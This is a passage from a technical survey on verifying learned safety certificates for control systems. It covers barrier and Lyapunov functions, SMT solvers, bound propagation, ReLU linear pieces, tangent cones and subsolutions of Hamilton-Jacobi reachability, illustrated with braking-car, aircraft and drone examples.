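The solver's tolerance causes a problem for Lyapunov functions at the target state, where the function and its rate of change are both zero. Users therefore exclude a small region around the target from the query. In one example, *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) removes a disc of radius 0.01 from one of radius 1. The result then doesn't cover behaviour inside the excluded region. Barrier functions avoid the tolerance problem if their boundary stays away from points where the function and its rate of change are both zero.

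A bug in the solver could still produce a false proof. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes a safeguard in which dReal outputs a logical proof of its answer and a separate theorem prover checks it.

### Writing a network as a formula

Fossil, a software tool that grew out of the method of Peruffo and colleagues, trains certificates and checks them with one of three solvers, Z3, dReal or CVC5. After training, its translator component writes the network and its rate of change as formulas and rounds the coefficients, because very small or very long numbers slow the solver down. The solver checks the rounded function, so the proof holds for that function, and an engineer has to deploy it instead of the original network.

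Peruffo and colleagues mostly use polynomial activations, so the whole network is one polynomial. Adding layers then greatly increases the computation needed, because composing polynomials multiplies their degrees. (Their paper adds the degrees, which understates the growth.) With three state variables, one layer of cubic activations gives a polynomial with at most 20 terms, while three such layers give degree 27 and up to 4,060 terms. They keep the degree low by alternating polynomial layers with linear ones. For their largest example, with eight state variables, they used two neurons with activations of degree one, so the certificate is a linear function of the state.

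Other activations slow the query in different ways. With tanh, each layer takes the previous layer's intervals as input, so overestimates like the −0.79 above build up and the solver has to split the state space more finely. With ReLU, each unit is either active or inactive, so a network with 32 units has about 4.3 billion combinations of cases, although no state produces most of them.

According to Peruffo and colleagues, the boundary clause is the bottleneck because it combines the complicated formula for dh/dt with a very thin set of states. Their program checks the other two clauses first and checks the boundary clause only if neither has a solution. If that check times out, the program widens the boundary to the band where |h| < 0.05. A proof for the band also covers the boundary, but a violation inside the band may be spurious.

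They also used Z3 to test polynomials from sum-of-squares programming, because the optimisation software computes with rounded numbers. The software produced candidates for five of eight benchmarks. Z3 proved one of them, refuted another and ran out of time on the other three, whose coefficients had many digits and very different sizes.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues combine a solver with the Lipschitz method in *Formal Synthesis of Barrier Certificates Using Fourier Kolmogorov-Arnold Network*. They build certificates from sines and cosines, check them with dReal, and retrain on the counterexamples it finds. If this has not produced a valid certificate after a set number of rounds, such as ten, their program switches to a Lipschitz check on a grid.

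### Which controller the claim is about

All these queries fix the controller in advance, but the CBF inequality only requires that some allowed control works at each state. A counterexample is a state where every allowed control fails, so the query has the form "there is an x such that, for every allowed u, the inequality fails". *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) extends δ-complete solving to such formulas. Edwards and colleagues expect these queries to scale poorly, so Fossil trains a controller alongside the certificate and checks the two together.

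Fixing the controller can make the check too lenient if the controller demands more than the hardware can deliver. If the formula for the car assumes braking at 11 m/s², more than twice what the brakes can deliver, the flawed candidate passes all three clauses. Edwards and colleagues note in *Fossil 2.0* that training can penalise large controls, but that the learned controller may not respect this soft constraint exactly.

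It can also make the check too strict. In *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023) trained a certificate for an aircraft that flies at constant speed and must avoid a tree trunk. The state consists of two position coordinates and the heading, and the control is the rate of turn. The certificate is a network with one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units. They ran dReal on the certificate with a nominal controller, which sets the rate of turn by a fixed formula, and dReal rejected the certificate at the state (−0.20, 0, −0.73).

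At that state the certificate's value is 0.0033, just inside the boundary. The nominal controller turns at about 1.4 radians per second, which makes the value fall at a rate of 1.30. If the aircraft flies straight, the value rises at a rate of 0.0095. In the version of this benchmark that Peruffo and colleagues describe, the tree is centred at the origin and has a radius of 0.2, so the aircraft is right at the tree's edge and flying away from it.

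Zhang and colleagues call such rejections false negatives. But dReal correctly rejected the claim it checked, that the nominal controller keeps the aircraft in the declared safe set. The state just isn't a counterexample to the weaker claim that some allowed control keeps the aircraft inside. The weaker claim is enough for a safety filter, but flying the nominal controller unfiltered requires the stronger one. Showing that one control works at one state doesn't prove the weaker claim, and Zhang and colleagues used a different method to check it at the remaining boundary states.

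Liu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls*, found a way to check the second claim with an ordinary dReal query. It applies when the controls enter the dynamics linearly, as in dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, and each control has its own lower and upper limit. As with the car's acceleration, the best choice is then always a limit, so a formula can replace "there is a control". In the sign convention used here, the condition at every boundary state is

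∇h·f + sum over j of (mⱼqⱼ + rⱼ|qⱼ|) > 0,

where qⱼ is the effect of control j on dh/dt, mⱼ is the midpoint of its range and rⱼ is half the width. For a car that can brake and accelerate at up to 5 m/s², the left side is −v + 5|∂h/∂v|. This is −10 for the flawed candidate above 19 m/s, so the query finds the flaw and no imaginary brakes can hide it. At the aircraft's rejected state, the left side is at least 0.0095 for any equal limits on left and right turns, so that state would pass.

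Liu also wants the system to settle at a target state, which requires a Lyapunov function as well. The same control must then satisfy two inequalities at the boundary, and the best control for one may violate the other. Liu uses Farkas' lemma for linear inequalities, which implies that either some control satisfies all the inequalities, or a weighted sum of them with non-negative weights is a contradiction. dReal therefore searches for a state and weights that produce a contradiction. If it returns "unsatisfiable", a suitable control exists at every boundary state.

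The weights are additional variables, so the query for a power converter with three state variables and two controls grows from three variables to nine. Checking both conditions took 75 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for the barrier condition alone. Liu then merges the two functions into one that certifies both safety and stability. The two original functions were built by hand, so these queries did not contain the nested layers of a trained network. The barrier function is a smooth maximum of the safety constraints, and the Lyapunov function is a quadratic.

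## Bounding the network and enumerating its linear pieces

SMT queries become slow when one formula contains both a network's nested layers and the dynamics. Bound propagation avoids this by replacing the network, over a small region of states, with simple functions that lie above and below it. ReLU networks also allow an exact approach, which lists the regions where the network is linear and checks each one.

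### Bounds on the output

The simplest version, interval bound propagation, passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. Consider a network for the braking car with two ReLU neurons and a direct connection from the distance d to the output:

a = max(0, v), b = max(0, 10 − v),
h = d + 20 − 4a − 2b.

This equals d − 2v up to 10 m/s and d − 4v + 20 above 10 m/s. The network is conservative, since it requires 20 m at 10 m/s, where the car can stop in 10 m, and 60 m at 20 m/s, where the car can stop in 40 m.

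For states with d between 30 and 32 and v between 8 and 12, a lies between 8 and 12 and b between 0 and 2. So h is at least 30 + 20 − 48 − 4 = −2 and at most 32 + 20 − 32 − 0 = 20. The true range is 2 to 16. The lower bound is too low because it combines the highest a, which occurs at v = 12, with the highest b, which occurs at v = 8.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the state. As *Verified SHAP* (2026), a paper on explaining network predictions, describes it, the method carries two linear functions through the network from the output back to the inputs. In the example, neuron a is always on, so a = v. Neuron b switches off at 10 m/s, and the line 6 − v/2, which joins its values at 8 and 12 m/s, lies above it in between. Substituting both gives

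h ≥ d + 20 − 4v − 2(6 − v/2) = d − 3v + 8.

The lowest value of this bound is 2, at d = 30 and v = 12, which is the true minimum of h. The linear bound therefore proves that h is positive throughout the region, while the interval bound is inconclusive. For smooth activations such as tanh, the program bounds the curve with chords and tangents.

### Bounds on the gradient

The CBF inequality also contains the gradient ∇h. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of Jacobian matrices, one for each layer. Each entry of a Jacobian is a weight multiplied by the slope of the activation function at the corresponding neuron. Vertovec and colleagues bound these slopes with straight lines too. For tanh, the slope is a bell-shaped curve that equals 1 at zero and falls towards zero on both sides.

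The product of two linear bounds is quadratic, so the result has to be made linear again. McCormick relaxation, a standard technique from optimisation, does this. If p is at least p₀ and q is at least q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀.

The upper limits of p and q give another lower bound in the same way, and pairing the upper limit of one with the lower limit of the other gives upper bounds on pq. For v between 8 and 12, the two lower bounds on v · v are 16v − 64 and 24v − 144. At v = 10 both equal 96, while the true value is 100 and interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of only 64. Vertovec and colleagues use the average of the two lower bounds, although they note that an optimised mixture could be tighter.

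Their program starts with the Jacobian of the last layer and works backward. At each step it expresses the running product and the next Jacobian in terms of the same neurons, multiplies them and relaxes the result to linear bounds. When it reaches the first layer, it has lower and upper bounds on each component of the gradient, both linear in the state.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024) presented an earlier method for ReLU networks in *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation*. Previous programs used interval arithmetic to multiply the gradient by the dynamics, which does not account for both depending on the same state. Hu and colleagues keep the bounds linear through this product. They cover the zero level set with small boxes and check the derivative condition only in those boxes. Like Liu, they use a formula for the best control, which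 avoids trying all 2ᵐ combinations of limits for m controls. The method verified a 20% higher share of the boundary than the baselines, but it treats the slope of a ReLU unit as a step from 0 to 1, which is not rigorous where the unit switches.

General-purpose verifiers can also bound gradients. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, explains how to add the gradient calculation to the network's computation graph and then bound the larger graph like any other network. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues say in *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (2026) that existing gradient bounds of this family are too loose to scale well. Their alternative, LightCROWN, computes tighter bounds by using the analytical properties of activations such as tanh.

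### Proved, refuted or split again

The dynamics need linear bounds too. Vertovec and colleagues take the first-order Taylor expansion around a point in the region and add a box that is guaranteed to contain the error. For example, if a vehicle's heading lies between 0 and 0.2 radians, the expansion of the sine of the heading around 0.1 is off by at most 0.001. If there is no formula for the dynamics, a Lipschitz constant can be used to compute the bounds. Bound propagation applies directly when the dynamics model is a network.

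Another McCormick relaxation combines the bounds on the gradient and the dynamics. After adding the bound on α(h), the program has linear functions below and above the quantity

c(x) = max over u in U of ∇h(x)·f(x, u) + α(h(x)),

which the CBF inequality requires to be non-negative wherever h ≥ 0.

The program divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three, and shapes with n + 1 corners in n dimensions. A linear function on a simplex has its minimum at a corner, so the program only has to evaluate each bound at n + 1 points. Each simplex has one of three outcomes:

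- **Proved:** the upper bound on h is negative at every corner, or the simplex contains only safe states and the lower bound on c is non-negative at every corner.
- **Refuted:** the simplex contains a state with h ≥ 0 that is unsafe or where the upper bound on c is negative.
- **Split:** the bounds settle neither question, so the program cuts the simplex in half at the midpoint of its longest edge and tests both halves.

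The two-neuron car network is an example, with boxes in place of triangles and α(h) = h. Under full braking, h changes at the rate −v + 5s, where s is 2 below 10 m/s and 4 above. For speeds from 8 to 12 m/s, the program uses only the fact that s lies between 2 and 4, so the rate is at least 10 − v. Adding the earlier bound on h gives c ≥ d − 4v + 18. This lower bound is never negative for d between 30 and 32, which proves the condition throughout the box.

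With d between 20 and 22, the same lower bound falls to −10 in one corner, although the inequality holds everywhere in the box. The upper bound isn't negative at any state, so the box isn't refuted either. Splitting the box at 10 m/s makes the network linear on each half, so the bounds become exact and both halves pass.

Vertovec and colleagues prefer simplices to boxes because the CBF inequality depends on several state variables at once, which makes cuts along a single axis less effective. Most of the splitting occurs where h or c is close to zero. For a cart balancing a pole, a system with four state variables, the program examined about three million simplices.

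Splitting works because the bounds tighten as the region shrinks and, as *Verified SHAP* notes, coincide when the region is a single point. With enough time and memory, the program therefore succeeds for a smooth network that satisfies the inequality with some margin. Without a margin, it may keep splitting forever. If a ReLU unit switches inside a simplex, the bounds on its slope remain 0 and 1 however small the simplex becomes. Vertovec and colleagues provide relaxations for ReLU but used tanh in all their experiments because it gave the largest safe sets.

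A refutation inside the declared set, away from its boundary, applies only to the α that they fixed, α(h) = h.

### Why the derivative test fails at a kink

A ReLU network is linear across all the states that turn on the same units. These states form a polyhedron, and each such polyhedron is one of the network's linear pieces. For speeds between 0 and 20 m/s, the car network has two pieces, which meet at a kink at 10 m/s. The network has no gradient at such a kink, so the usual CBF theorem does not apply.

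Kinks take up no volume, and it is tempting to check the derivative everywhere else and ignore them. Zhang and colleagues give a counterexample in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*. The system has two state variables and one control:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u,
dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂.

The candidate is h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, which a network with four ReLU units can represent exactly. Its declared safe set is a diamond with corners at distance 1 from the origin. Zhang and colleagues place no limit on u, but the example also works if u must stay between −5 and 5.

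On each flat side of the diamond, some allowed control keeps h from falling. The upper right side requires u ≤ −5x₂, and the upper left side requires u ≥ 5x₂ − 2x₁. Close to the top corner, where x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the controller must therefore push with full force, left on the upper right side and right on the upper left. At the corner, x₂ grows at a rate of 5 whatever the control, so the system leaves the set.

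Trajectories also leave the diamond from states away from the corner. Since x₁ is at most 1 in the diamond, x₂ grows wherever it is above 0.2, so every trajectory that starts there eventually leaves. Below −0.2, x₂ falls and trajectories leave in the same way. These states make up 64% of the diamond. Yet randomly drawn boundary states would almost surely all pass the derivative test, since only the top and bottom corners fail. A test on simplices could also pass if their edges happened to lie along x₁ = 0, because each simplex could use a different control.

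### Tangent cones

The remedy is to replace the gradient with the tangent cone, which describes the directions in which the system can move without leaving the set. At a boundary state x, the cone contains a direction z if the distance from x + τz to the set, divided by τ, approaches zero as τ does. Where the boundary is smooth, the cone is the half-space on the inner side, and testing whether it contains the velocity is the same as testing whether h falls.

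Under the general form of Nagumo's theorem, a closed set is invariant exactly when, at every boundary state, some allowed control gives a velocity in the tangent cone. At the top of the diamond, the cone contains only directions that point down at least as steeply as the two sides. The velocity there is (u, 5), which points up for every u, so the candidate fails.

Zhang and colleagues translate this theorem into a condition on the network's weights. For every boundary state, there must be an adjacent piece and an allowed control such that

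- the value of h, calculated with the gradient of that piece, does not fall;
- the input of every unit that is exactly at its switching point does not decrease if the unit is on in that piece, and does not increase if it is off.

The requirement on the units keeps the system from immediately moving into another piece, where the gradient would be different. At the top of the diamond, staying in the right piece requires u ≥ 0, while keeping h from falling there requires u ≤ −5. The corresponding conditions for the left piece are u ≤ 0 and u ≥ 5, so no control satisfies both conditions for either piece.

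Many kinks are harmless because one control works for all adjacent pieces. When the car is 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s, full braking keeps h constant under the gradient for lower speeds and raises it under the gradient for higher speeds. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a shared control is sufficient, and it is easier to check than the full condition.

A safety filter has to treat kinks the same way. At an ordinary state, it solves one quadratic program, as with a smooth CBF. At a kink, it solves one quadratic program for each adjacent piece, with the extra constraints on the switching units, and chooses the solution closest to the proposed control.

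### Checking pieces and their intersections

To apply the condition, Zhang and colleagues first have to find the relevant pieces. Trying every on-off pattern is impossible for all but the smallest networks, so their program narrows the search:

1. Divide the state space into boxes, compute linear bounds on h over each box, and keep the boxes where h might be zero.
2. In each remaining box, use interval bounds to find the units that might switch, and list the possible on-off patterns.
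3. Use linear programming to discard patterns that contain no boundary state in the box.
4. Find the groups of pieces that meet at a boundary state.

The program then checks the interior of each piece and every intersection separately. Like Liu's queries for dReal, it uses Farkas' lemma to eliminate the control from the condition that no allowed control works, but it searches for failing states with a nonlinear optimiser. The check is much easier without limits on the control, because a state inside a piece can then fail only if the control has no effect on h and h falls on its own.

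There can be many intersections. If ten pieces meet at one state, they form up to 1,023 groups, and Ren and colleagues say that enumerating these groups is the most computationally demanding part of the method. In *SEEV*, Zhang and colleagues later replaced the grid of boxes with a search from piece to neighbouring piece, but they still check the intersections.

The nonlinear optimiser may stop at a local minimum, so finding no violation is a proof only if the minimum is known to be global. A reported violation can also be spurious. The condition for a single piece applies only to its interior, but standard optimisers cannot handle strict inequalities, so in practice the search includes the edges too. A piece that touches the boundary only at a corner can then fail the condition even though the set is invariant. Ren and colleagues therefore argue that the method can verify a certificate but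 cannot refute one.

### Using only the pieces that carry the boundary

Ren and colleagues eliminate the intersections for systems without a control input, which include any system with a fixed continuous controller. Their method relies on the difference between the Bouligand tangent cone, defined above, and the Clarke tangent cone, which is smaller because its directions must also work from nearby states in the set.

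At the inner corner of an L-shaped room, for example, a robot can move in any direction except into the quarter that the wall occupies. These directions form the Bouligand cone. From points on either adjoining wall, the robot must not move towards that wall. The Clarke cone contains only the directions that satisfy the restrictions from both walls, which make up a quarter of all directions.

Francis Clarke and colleagues proved that, for a system without a control input, testing the velocity against either cone at every boundary state gives the same answer. Because the velocity is continuous, if it satisfies one wall's restriction all the way up to the corner, it also satisfies it at the corner. This reasoning does not carry over to a controlled system, which can choose different controls on the two sides of a kink.

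The Clarke cone leads to a simpler condition. Ren and colleagues call a piece valid if the zero level set passes through its interior or contains one of its faces. Pieces that the level set only touches at a corner or an edge don't count. On a valid piece, the network is a linear function w·x + b. The declared set is invariant if and only if

w·f(x) ≥ 0

at every boundary state x in every valid piece, including the states on its edges. The theorem assumes that the set has an interior and that h is positive there and zero only on the boundary.

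The car network under full braking satisfies both conditions, since the left side is 10 − v for speeds up to 10 m/s and 20 − v for speeds from 10 to 20 m/s. In the diamond example, the top corner belongs to both upper pieces. One requires u ≤ −5 and the other requires u ≥ 5, so the condition rejects the diamond for every continuous controller.

Since the network is linear on each piece, the remaining queries contain no nested layers. The program first runs an optimiser that tries to make w·f(x) negative. Any boundary state with a negative value refutes invariance. If the optimiser finds none and the dynamics are linear, linear programming gives the true minimum, which decides the query. For other dynamics, an SMT solver has to complete the proof. Ren and colleagues used dReal for their nonlinear examples, and a "δ-satisfiable" result from dReal is inconclusive.

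As with dReal's rejection of the aircraft certificate, a refutation applies only to the system with its fixed controller.

### From piece to neighbouring piece

To find the valid pieces, Ren and colleagues start with a state where h is positive and another where it is negative, such as a starting state and an unsafe state. They repeatedly halve the line segment between them, keeping the half on which h changes sign, until the two ends are very close together. Interval bounds on a small box around both ends show which units might switch there. The program tries the possible patterns of these units until it finds a valid piece.

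From there, the search follows the boundary. For each face of the current piece, it solves a linear program to look for a boundary state on that face. If there is one, the search lists all the on-off patterns possible at that state, tests which belong to valid pieces, and adds those pieces to its list. The search ends when every piece on the list has been processed.

This finds every valid piece if the boundary is connected, meaning that it consists of a single part. The boundary of a learned set may have several parts. For example, a set that surrounds an obstacle can have an outer edge and a separate edge around the obstacle. The algorithm doesn't check whether the boundary is connected, and it can produce a false proof if the boundary isn't.

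A network may be negative on the unsafe region and also, by mistake, in a small bubble between that region and the starting states. The halving procedure may then end at the edge of the bubble. If the system never enters the bubble, every check succeeds even though the program never examined the boundary around the unsafe region. The grid of Zhang and colleagues would find both boundaries, but it would need as much computation as grids usually do.

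### What the boundary leaves out

The methods differ in the systems they cover and in the reasons for an inconclusive result:

| Method | Networks | Control | States checked | Why the result may be unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertovec and colleagues | tanh, sigmoid, ReLU, leaky ReLU | Best allowed | Whole region | Too little margin or time to finish splitting |
| Hu and colleagues | ReLU | Best allowed | Boxes around the boundary | Bounds too loose |
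| Zhang and colleagues | ReLU | Best allowed | Boundary pieces and their intersections | Local minimum or spurious violation |
| Ren and colleagues | ReLU and other piecewise linear networks | Fixed | Valid pieces | dReal returns "δ-satisfiable" |

A trajectory cannot leave the set without crossing its boundary, so it is enough to check the boundary, which saves a lot of work. A single layer of 32 ReLU units divides a plane into at most 529 pieces, but a network of that size had only 48 valid pieces in one of Ren and colleagues' two-dimensional examples. In three dimensions, the maximum is 5,489 pieces, and their example had 168 valid ones. Finding the pieces still took most of the computing time in nearly all their experiments.

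But Zhang and colleagues search for unsafe states only on the boundary, where h = 0, so their check would miss an obstacle that lies entirely inside the declared set. Ren and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the unsafe states form one connected region and evaluating the network at one of them. If that state is outside the declared set and the region does not touch the boundary, the whole region is outside. With several separate obstacles, one would have to test a state in each.

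A boundary proof also doesn't show that a quadratic-program filter has a solution at every state inside the set for the α it uses. Vertovec and colleagues' method checks the CBF inequality throughout the declared set, which is one reason it has to examine so many more states.

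## Proving that a learned reachability function errs on the safe side

A trained network never exactly satisfies the equation that defines a reachability value function, but it can still guarantee safety. Like a barrier certificate, it only has to satisfy the right inequalities. If they hold at every state and time, the learned function cannot exceed the true value function, so every state it declares safe is safe.

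### An inequality in place of the equation

Write W(x, t) for the learned function and

q(x, t) = ∂W/∂t + max over u, min over w of ∇W·f(x, u, w)

for the rate at which W changes when the controller and the disturbance both play their best. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation requires the smaller of l − W and q to be zero. A subsolution only has to keep both from being negative:

W(x, t) ≤ l(x) and q(x, t) ≥ 0 at every state and time.

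The comparison principle states that a subsolution lies on or below the true value function V everywhere. For a smooth W, the reason is short. Start from x at time t and always apply the control that attains the maximum in q. Whatever the disturbance does, W cannot fall along the trajectory, so at every later time s

l(x(s)) ≥ W(x(s), s) ≥ W(x, t).

The controller has kept the margin at W(x, t) or above. Since V is the best worst-case margin, V(x, t) is at least W(x, t). The states where W is negative therefore include the whole backward reachable tube.

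Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, give this argument for systems without disturbances, where the safe set requires q ≥ 0 only at states with W ≥ 0. They also show that a quadratic-program filter based on such a W has a solution at every state in the declared set. In principle, the weaker requirement need not reduce accuracy, because subsolutions can come arbitrarily close to the true value at every safe state.

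### From a residual bound to a shift

A trained network usually violates q ≥ 0 somewhere. Suppose we have proved that W ≤ l and q ≥ −δ at every state and time. The function W − δ(T − t) has the same gradient in x as W, and its time derivative is larger by δ, so it is a subsolution. Therefore V ≥ W − δ(T − t), and every state with W ≥ δT is safe.

For the braking car, a horizon of four seconds is long enough to stop from 20 m/s. If training produces d − 0.0975v², the learned function overestimates the braking slightly and accepts a distance of 39 m at 20 m/s, which is one metre too short. Under full braking, its value changes at −v + 0.975v = −0.025v, which is −0.5 at worst. So δ is 0.5, the shift over four seconds is 2 m, and the shifted set requires 41 m at 20 m/s. A shift of 1 m would have been enough, but the bound applies the worst rate to all four seconds, although the violation shrinks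 as the car slows. Within the box of distances up to 50 m, the shifted set leaves out about 4.5% of the true safe set.

The flawed candidate with a kink at 19 m/s does much worse. Above that speed its value falls at a rate of 10, so the shift is 40 m and only 9% of the safe set remains. Yet the candidate is never more than 2 m too high, because a braking car leaves the faulty speed band within 0.2 seconds. (The kink itself does no harm here, since full braking is the best control on both sides.)

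The shift grows with the horizon, so it is useless when the horizon is unlimited. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) gives an example from stability analysis in which the state decays exponentially towards zero. The residual never exceeds an arbitrarily small δ, but it shrinks so slowly along the trajectory that its total is infinite and gives no bound on the error. Liu instead bounds the residual by a fraction of the running cost, which also vanishes at the target. A worst-margin value function has no running cost, so the straightforward option for an unlimited horizon is to prove q ≥ 0 outright.

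### Errors that hide in kinks

The inequalities have to hold even where W is not differentiable. Jang and Xiao prove that, without disturbances, a Lipschitz function that has the right final values and satisfies the equation almost everywhere lies on or above the true value function, so any error is on the unsafe side.

For example, suppose a drone sinks at 1 m/s over a V-shaped valley and can move sideways at up to 1 m/s. The ground at horizontal position x has height |x|, and the margin is the drone's height above the ground, l = y − |x|. Over a slope, the drone can keep its clearance by flying towards the middle at full speed, because the ground beneath it then drops as fast as it sinks. The function W = l therefore satisfies the equation everywhere except at x = 0, where there is no lower ground to fly to. A drone half a metre above the lowest point hits the ground after half a second,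 but W is positive there, which would mean the drone is safe for a one-second horizon.

Random samples would almost surely miss the line x = 0. A smooth network has to round off the kink, which spreads the violation over a narrow band where q falls to −1. Narrowing the band shrinks the average residual, but checking every state still gives δ = 1. The resulting shift of 1 m equals the error in the middle of the valley.

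True value functions also have kinks of the opposite kind. If a car heads straight for an obstacle, steering left and steering right may be equally good. A function that smooths out the kink has zero slope with respect to heading there, as if steering made no difference, and q becomes negative. Jang and Xiao therefore let their network compute four functions and take their maximum, because a maximum can have such a kink. The inequality then only has to hold for whichever function is highest.

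### Bounding the error in both directions

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, set out to prove how far a learned function can be from the true one. They write the Hamilton-Jacobi equation in an equivalent form,

∂V/∂t + min { 0, max over u, min over w of ∇V·f } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x),

and then check two conditions on the learned function W:

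- |W(x, T) − l(x)| ≤ ε₁ at every state;
- the left side of the equation, computed for W, lies between −ε₂ and ε₂ at every state and time.

If both hold, W is within ε₁ + ε₂(T − t) of the true value function. Lowering W by this amount gives a set that is certainly safe, and raising it by the same amount gives a set that contains every safe state. States in the second set but not the first remain undecided.

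dReal searches for a violation of either condition, and an "unsatisfiable" result proves both. In the demonstration, the system is a point with two state variables, position and velocity, and the control is its acceleration. The network has one hidden layer of 16 sine neurons, after a first layer that supplies powers of the inputs. Because the worst residual determines the bound, the training loss includes the largest residual in each batch as well as the average.

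dReal certified a total error of 0.30 in 23 minutes. After a round of retraining on a counterexample it certified 0.27, and the same network then passed at 0.243 after another 92 minutes. At 0.219 dReal found a new counterexample, and further training could not reach that level. For scale, the example asks which states the system can reach from a disc where squared position plus squared velocity is at most 0.5. Adding 0.243 to that limit would enlarge the disc's area by almost half.

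Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that dReal limits the size of the network. Their formula also works with a residual bound estimated from samples, but they say the result is then not a formal certificate.

Any such proof covers a bounded region, but the comparison argument follows a trajectory that may leave it. Gim, Yang and Kim (2026), in *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations*, address this by adding inequalities on the edge of the region. In their example, random noise, a controller and a stronger adversary all push a single state variable along a line. The adversary succeeds if the state is between −0.5 and 0.5 at time 1. They train one network to stay below the adversary's probability of success and another to stay above it. On the edge, the lower network's output must be at most 0 and the upper network's at least 1.

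Interval arithmetic over 200,000 to 240,000 cells per network proved that neither residual exceeds 0.1 in the harmful direction, so each probability shifts by at most 0.1. The adversary has at least an even chance from every start within 0.546 of the centre, and less than an even chance from starts between 1.332 and 2.258 away. Starts between 0.546 and 1.332 away remain undecided, as do those beyond 2.258, where the edge condition raises the upper function. Gim and colleagues also trained networks for systems with three, four and ten state variables but did not prove residual bounds for them.

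### Proving only the sign

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, do not try to bound the error at all. They work in discrete time with a fixed policy, for which the true value function satisfies V(x) = min { l(x), V(x′) }, where x′ is the next state. They consider it almost impossible to prove this equation for a network, and prove two implications instead. In the sign convention used here, these are:

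- if V(x) ≥ 0, then l(x) ≥ 0;
- if V(x) ≥ 0, then V(x′) ≥ 0.

The first excludes unsafe states from the declared set, and the second makes the set invariant under the policy. Every run that starts in the set therefore stays safe indefinitely, without any shift.

Both conditions concern only the sign of V. A function that equals 1 on a safe invariant set and −1 everywhere else would satisfy them, although it does not even approximately solve the equation. An engineer can use a verified V to conclude that a state is safe, but not to determine how close the system will come to danger. Knowing that a state is safe is enough for a switching filter that checks whether the next state stays in the set.

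Training has three stages: pre-training with the discounted update of Fisac and colleagues, a gradient search for counterexamples to retrain on, and verification once the search stops finding any. The verifier uses mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU unit whose input z lies between a and b, with a negative and b positive, a variable s that is either 0 or 1 selects the case:

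y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z − a(1 − s), y ≤ bs.

These constraints force the output y to equal z when s = 1 and zero when s = 0. The solver looks for a state with V(x) ≥ 0 and V(x′) ≤ 0. If none exists, the set is invariant.

This encoding requires every function in the problem to be piecewise linear. In seven of Yang and colleagues' nine tasks, the dynamics or the safety constraint is nonlinear, so they replace it with a trained network. The proof then holds for the trained network, and they do not bound how much the network differs from the original equations.

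Discrete time can introduce an error even when the formulas are exact. Suppose a model of the braking car advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, and the real car needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. The model gives a stopping distance of 41 m if it uses the speed at the start of each step, but 39 m if it uses the speed at the end. In the second case, a correct proof about the model would classify a real car as safe when it is one metre too close to stop.

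### Building half of the condition into the network

ConDR, the method of Givens and colleagues, satisfies one of the two subsolution inequalities by construction and trains the network towards the other. With τ = T − t for the remaining time and N for the raw network output, the learned function is

V(x, t) = l(x) − τ · softplus(N(x, t)),

where softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) is always positive. For any weights, V equals l at the final time and lies below it at all earlier times. The older construction l + τN guaranteed only the final condition.

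The remaining inequality is q ≥ 0. Training aims for q ≥ ε, with ε = 0.02 in most experiments, so that errors smaller than ε do no harm. The loss is

mean of max(0, ε − q)
+ 1.2 × mean of min { |q − ε|, l − V }
+ 0.15 × mean of max(0, q − ε).

With the first term alone, a function that labels every state unsafe would pass. For the car, V = d − 20τ satisfies both subsolution inequalities, because q = 20 − v is never negative for speeds up to 20 m/s. This function treats the car as if it drove at top speed until the horizon. With four seconds left, it requires a distance of 80 m at any speed, which rules out every state in the box.

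The other two terms counteract this. The exact solution of the shifted problem satisfies either q = ε or V = l at each state and time, and the second term penalises functions that satisfy neither. The third penalises an excess in q, but far less than the first penalises a shortfall. When Givens and colleagues removed both terms and set ε to zero, the network classified every state as unsafe in a two-aircraft problem. With the resulting filter, 35% of runs ended in a crash, about twice as many as with no filter. The filter presumably kept overriding the main controller with controls computed from a meaningless gradient.

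By the paper's first theorem, the exact solution of the shifted problem lies below the true value function by at most ετ. With ε = 0.02 and a one-second horizon, a perfectly trained function would therefore be at most 0.02 too low, in units where the aircraft collide at a distance of 0.25. The second theorem covers errors in the model. If q ≥ ε everywhere under the engineer's model, and the real dynamics change q by at most ε, then V is still a subsolution for the real system. For the car's exact function, a wet road that cuts braking from 5 to 4 m/s² changes q by v/5, so covering this error at 20 m/s would require ε = 4.

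Neither theorem shows that a trained network is safe. The first is about the function the network is trained to approximate. The second assumes that an inequality holds at every state, but Givens and colleagues checked it only at sampled states. In their experiments, though, ConDR produced fewer collisions than plain DeepReach.

### What the sampled bound leaves open

For the trained networks, Givens and colleagues estimate the shift from their 200,000 samples. They sort the samples by how badly they violate the inequalities and take the violation at rank 198,137 as δ, which very probably covers 99% of the sampled domain. Shifting by this δ gives the following unsafe sets, as shares of the state space:

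| System | State variables | δ for ConDR | Unsafe share, ConDR | Unsafe share, DeepReach | Exact unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative position | 3 | 0.004 | 9.7% | 11.6% | 8.6% |
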